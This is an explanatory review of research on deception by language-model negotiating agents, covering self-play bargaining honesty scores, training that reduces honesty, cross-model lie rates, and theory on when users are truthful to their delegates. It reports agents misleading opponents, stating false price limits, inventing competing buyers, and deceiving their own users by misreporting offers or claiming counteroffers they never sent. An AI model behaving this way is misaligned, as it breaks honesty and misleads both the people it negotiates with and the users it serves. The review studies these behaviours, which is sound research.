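Five models each bargained against copies of themselves in 320 trials. In some trials, one agent knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a range for its opponent's. A language model that could see the true limits rated how honest the informed agent was about its own limit. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, 2 meant withholding information without misleading, and 4 meant full openness even against the agent's own interest. The table gives the informed agent's average honesty score and its share of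 the available gains.

| Model | Honesty of informed seller | Its share | Honesty of informed buyer | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 29% | 1.02 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 28% | 1.01 | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 33% | 1.16 | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 41% | 1.26 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 42% | 1.23 | 35% |

The informed agents usually misled their opponents without lying outright. Exceptions included a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

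Economic theory predicts that the better-informed party will get more than half of the gains, but the informed agents in this experiment got less than half. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed agents made ambitious offers and the informed ones conceded. They conclude that the deception brought no benefit, but the experiment can't show whether it did. Each model bargained with itself, so whatever one copy gained in a deal came from the other, and there was no group of honest agents for comparison.

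The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it mainly for its share of the gains. Training it as a buyer moved the price in its favor by about 45 percent of the available gains and lowered its honesty score by 0.35. Training it as a seller moved the price in its favor by 35 or 47 percent, depending on the method, and lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72. With one method, the trained seller's average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading.

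A version trained against itself in both roles closed fewer deals than the original model, and the two sides together lost up to 14 percent of the available gains. Nobody had rewarded these models for deception. Their messages stayed bland, and training mainly changed their price demands.

### Whether lying pays against other models

Testing whether the more deceptive model does better requires different models to negotiate with each other. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 models, using cases from business-school negotiation courses. Each side had private utilities, a private outside option and up to six rounds to reach an agreement. The project collected more than 25,000 transcripts, and language models judged how often each agent lied.

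Lie rates were about 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 percent for GPT-5.2, 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 16 percent for Grok 3 and 11 percent for Grok 4. Lie rates also depended on what was being negotiated. For o4-mini-high, the rate was 6 percent in negotiations over several issues and 47 percent in negotiations over price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that negotiators who discuss only price have few arguments except claims the other side can't check, such as claims about costs, urgency or competing quotes.

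Models that lied more than their opponents got slightly more of the gains, about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of relative lying. A one-standard-deviation advantage in reputation, which other language models judged from the transcripts, was associated with 1.8 points less. These are correlations, and aggressive bargaining could cause both the lies and the larger share.

The overall lie rate is also only indirect evidence about false utilities, because it combines claims that misstate the disagreement point, such as a false claim about a competing quote, with other falsehoods.

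### Agents that harden their users' preferences

An agent may also exaggerate preferences that its user described honestly. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in seven negotiation games, such as selling a car or dividing camping supplies. In half of the 11,200 runs, the agents received their users' preferences as written instructions and then bargained alone. In the other half, one agent could consult a simulated user, who had to approve the deal.

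Agents with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average than agents without one. They also presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit more often, in 17.4 percent of runs compared with 2.9 percent. One user described a target as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable.

This comes closest to the lie in Armstrong's argument, because the agent declares acceptable outcomes to be unacceptable. But it was almost unrelated to how much the agent earned. Some agents also threatened to turn to nonexistent buyers, which amounts to inventing an outside offer. Pan and colleagues counted these threats as unsupported urgency, a category that appeared in fewer than 1 percent of runs.

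Some of the hardening could come from agents misreading what the user said, rather than from the user's presence. Agents with a user had to learn the preferences through conversation, while the others had them in writing.

Most of the other deception in the study did not involve false utilities. In 14.3 percent of runs with a user, the agent deceived or unjustifiably pressured its own user, for example by misreporting the other side's offer or claiming to have sent a counteroffer it never sent. The figure was 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. When the user only told the agent to decide, the extra earnings disappeared, but the agent still behaved this way in 8.6 percent of runs. A user who is misled about the offers may approve a deal they would otherwise have refused, even if every preference reached the other side accurately.

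### When honesty toward one's own agent pays

Users can deceive their agents too. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, asks when a user does best to describe their preferences honestly to the agent that acts for them. The answer depends on a quantity called *within-range regret*, which is

The most a user can expect to gain by misreporting is the highest utility they could expect from any action that some report would make the agent take, minus the utility they expect after an honest report.

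This is also the most the user can gain by lying to the agent, since a lie can only lead the agent to an action that some report produces. Honesty is therefore best exactly when an honest report leads the agent to the best of these actions for the user.

Suppose a user values an object at 200 and faces one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 300. The highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. A bid of b earns the user (200 − b) × b/300 on average, which is highest at b = 100. If the agent bids the value the user reports, an honest user earns nothing and should report 100 instead. If the agent bids half the reported value, the user does best by reporting 200 honestly, because the agent then bids 100.

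A safeguard against high bids can make lying profitable. Suppose the operator adds one that cuts the part of any bid above 40 to two fifths of its size. If the user honestly reports 200, the agent bids 100, the safeguard lowers the bid to 64, and the user expects to earn 29.0. If the user instead reports 380, the agent bids 190, the safeguard lowers the bid to 100, and the user expects to earn 33.3.

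Dube proves a general version of this. If a restriction keeps an honest user from the best action but leaves that action available through some other report, the user gains by lying. To prevent this, the operator can either make that action unavailable under every report or let the agent choose the best action that the restriction allows.

Dube tested this on 25 language models by applying the safeguard to their bids without telling them. With every model, the user could gain by overstating the object's value by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 on average. This mostly reflects the design of the safeguard, since 17 of the models followed the same sensible bidding rule. A strict cap of 40 removed the incentive to lie but reduced the average profit from competent bidding from about 37.5 to 21.3. When five of the models could choose from a menu of permitted bids, four picked the best one after an honest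 report. GPT-4o bid too much, so its user could gain by understating the value.

Dube's experiments cover only auctions, and the paper lists bargaining as an open problem. The earlier example of dividing one unit shows how the result would apply to bargaining. Under the Nash solution, a cautious A got a third by being honest and half by claiming to be risk-neutral. If A's agent passes on whatever A says, A does better by lying to the agent. If the agent always declares A to be risk-neutral, A gets half by reporting honestly and has no reason to lie to the agent, but the arbitrator still receives a false utility function. A developer could forbid the agent to change what its user reports, but A would then have to lie to the agent to get half.
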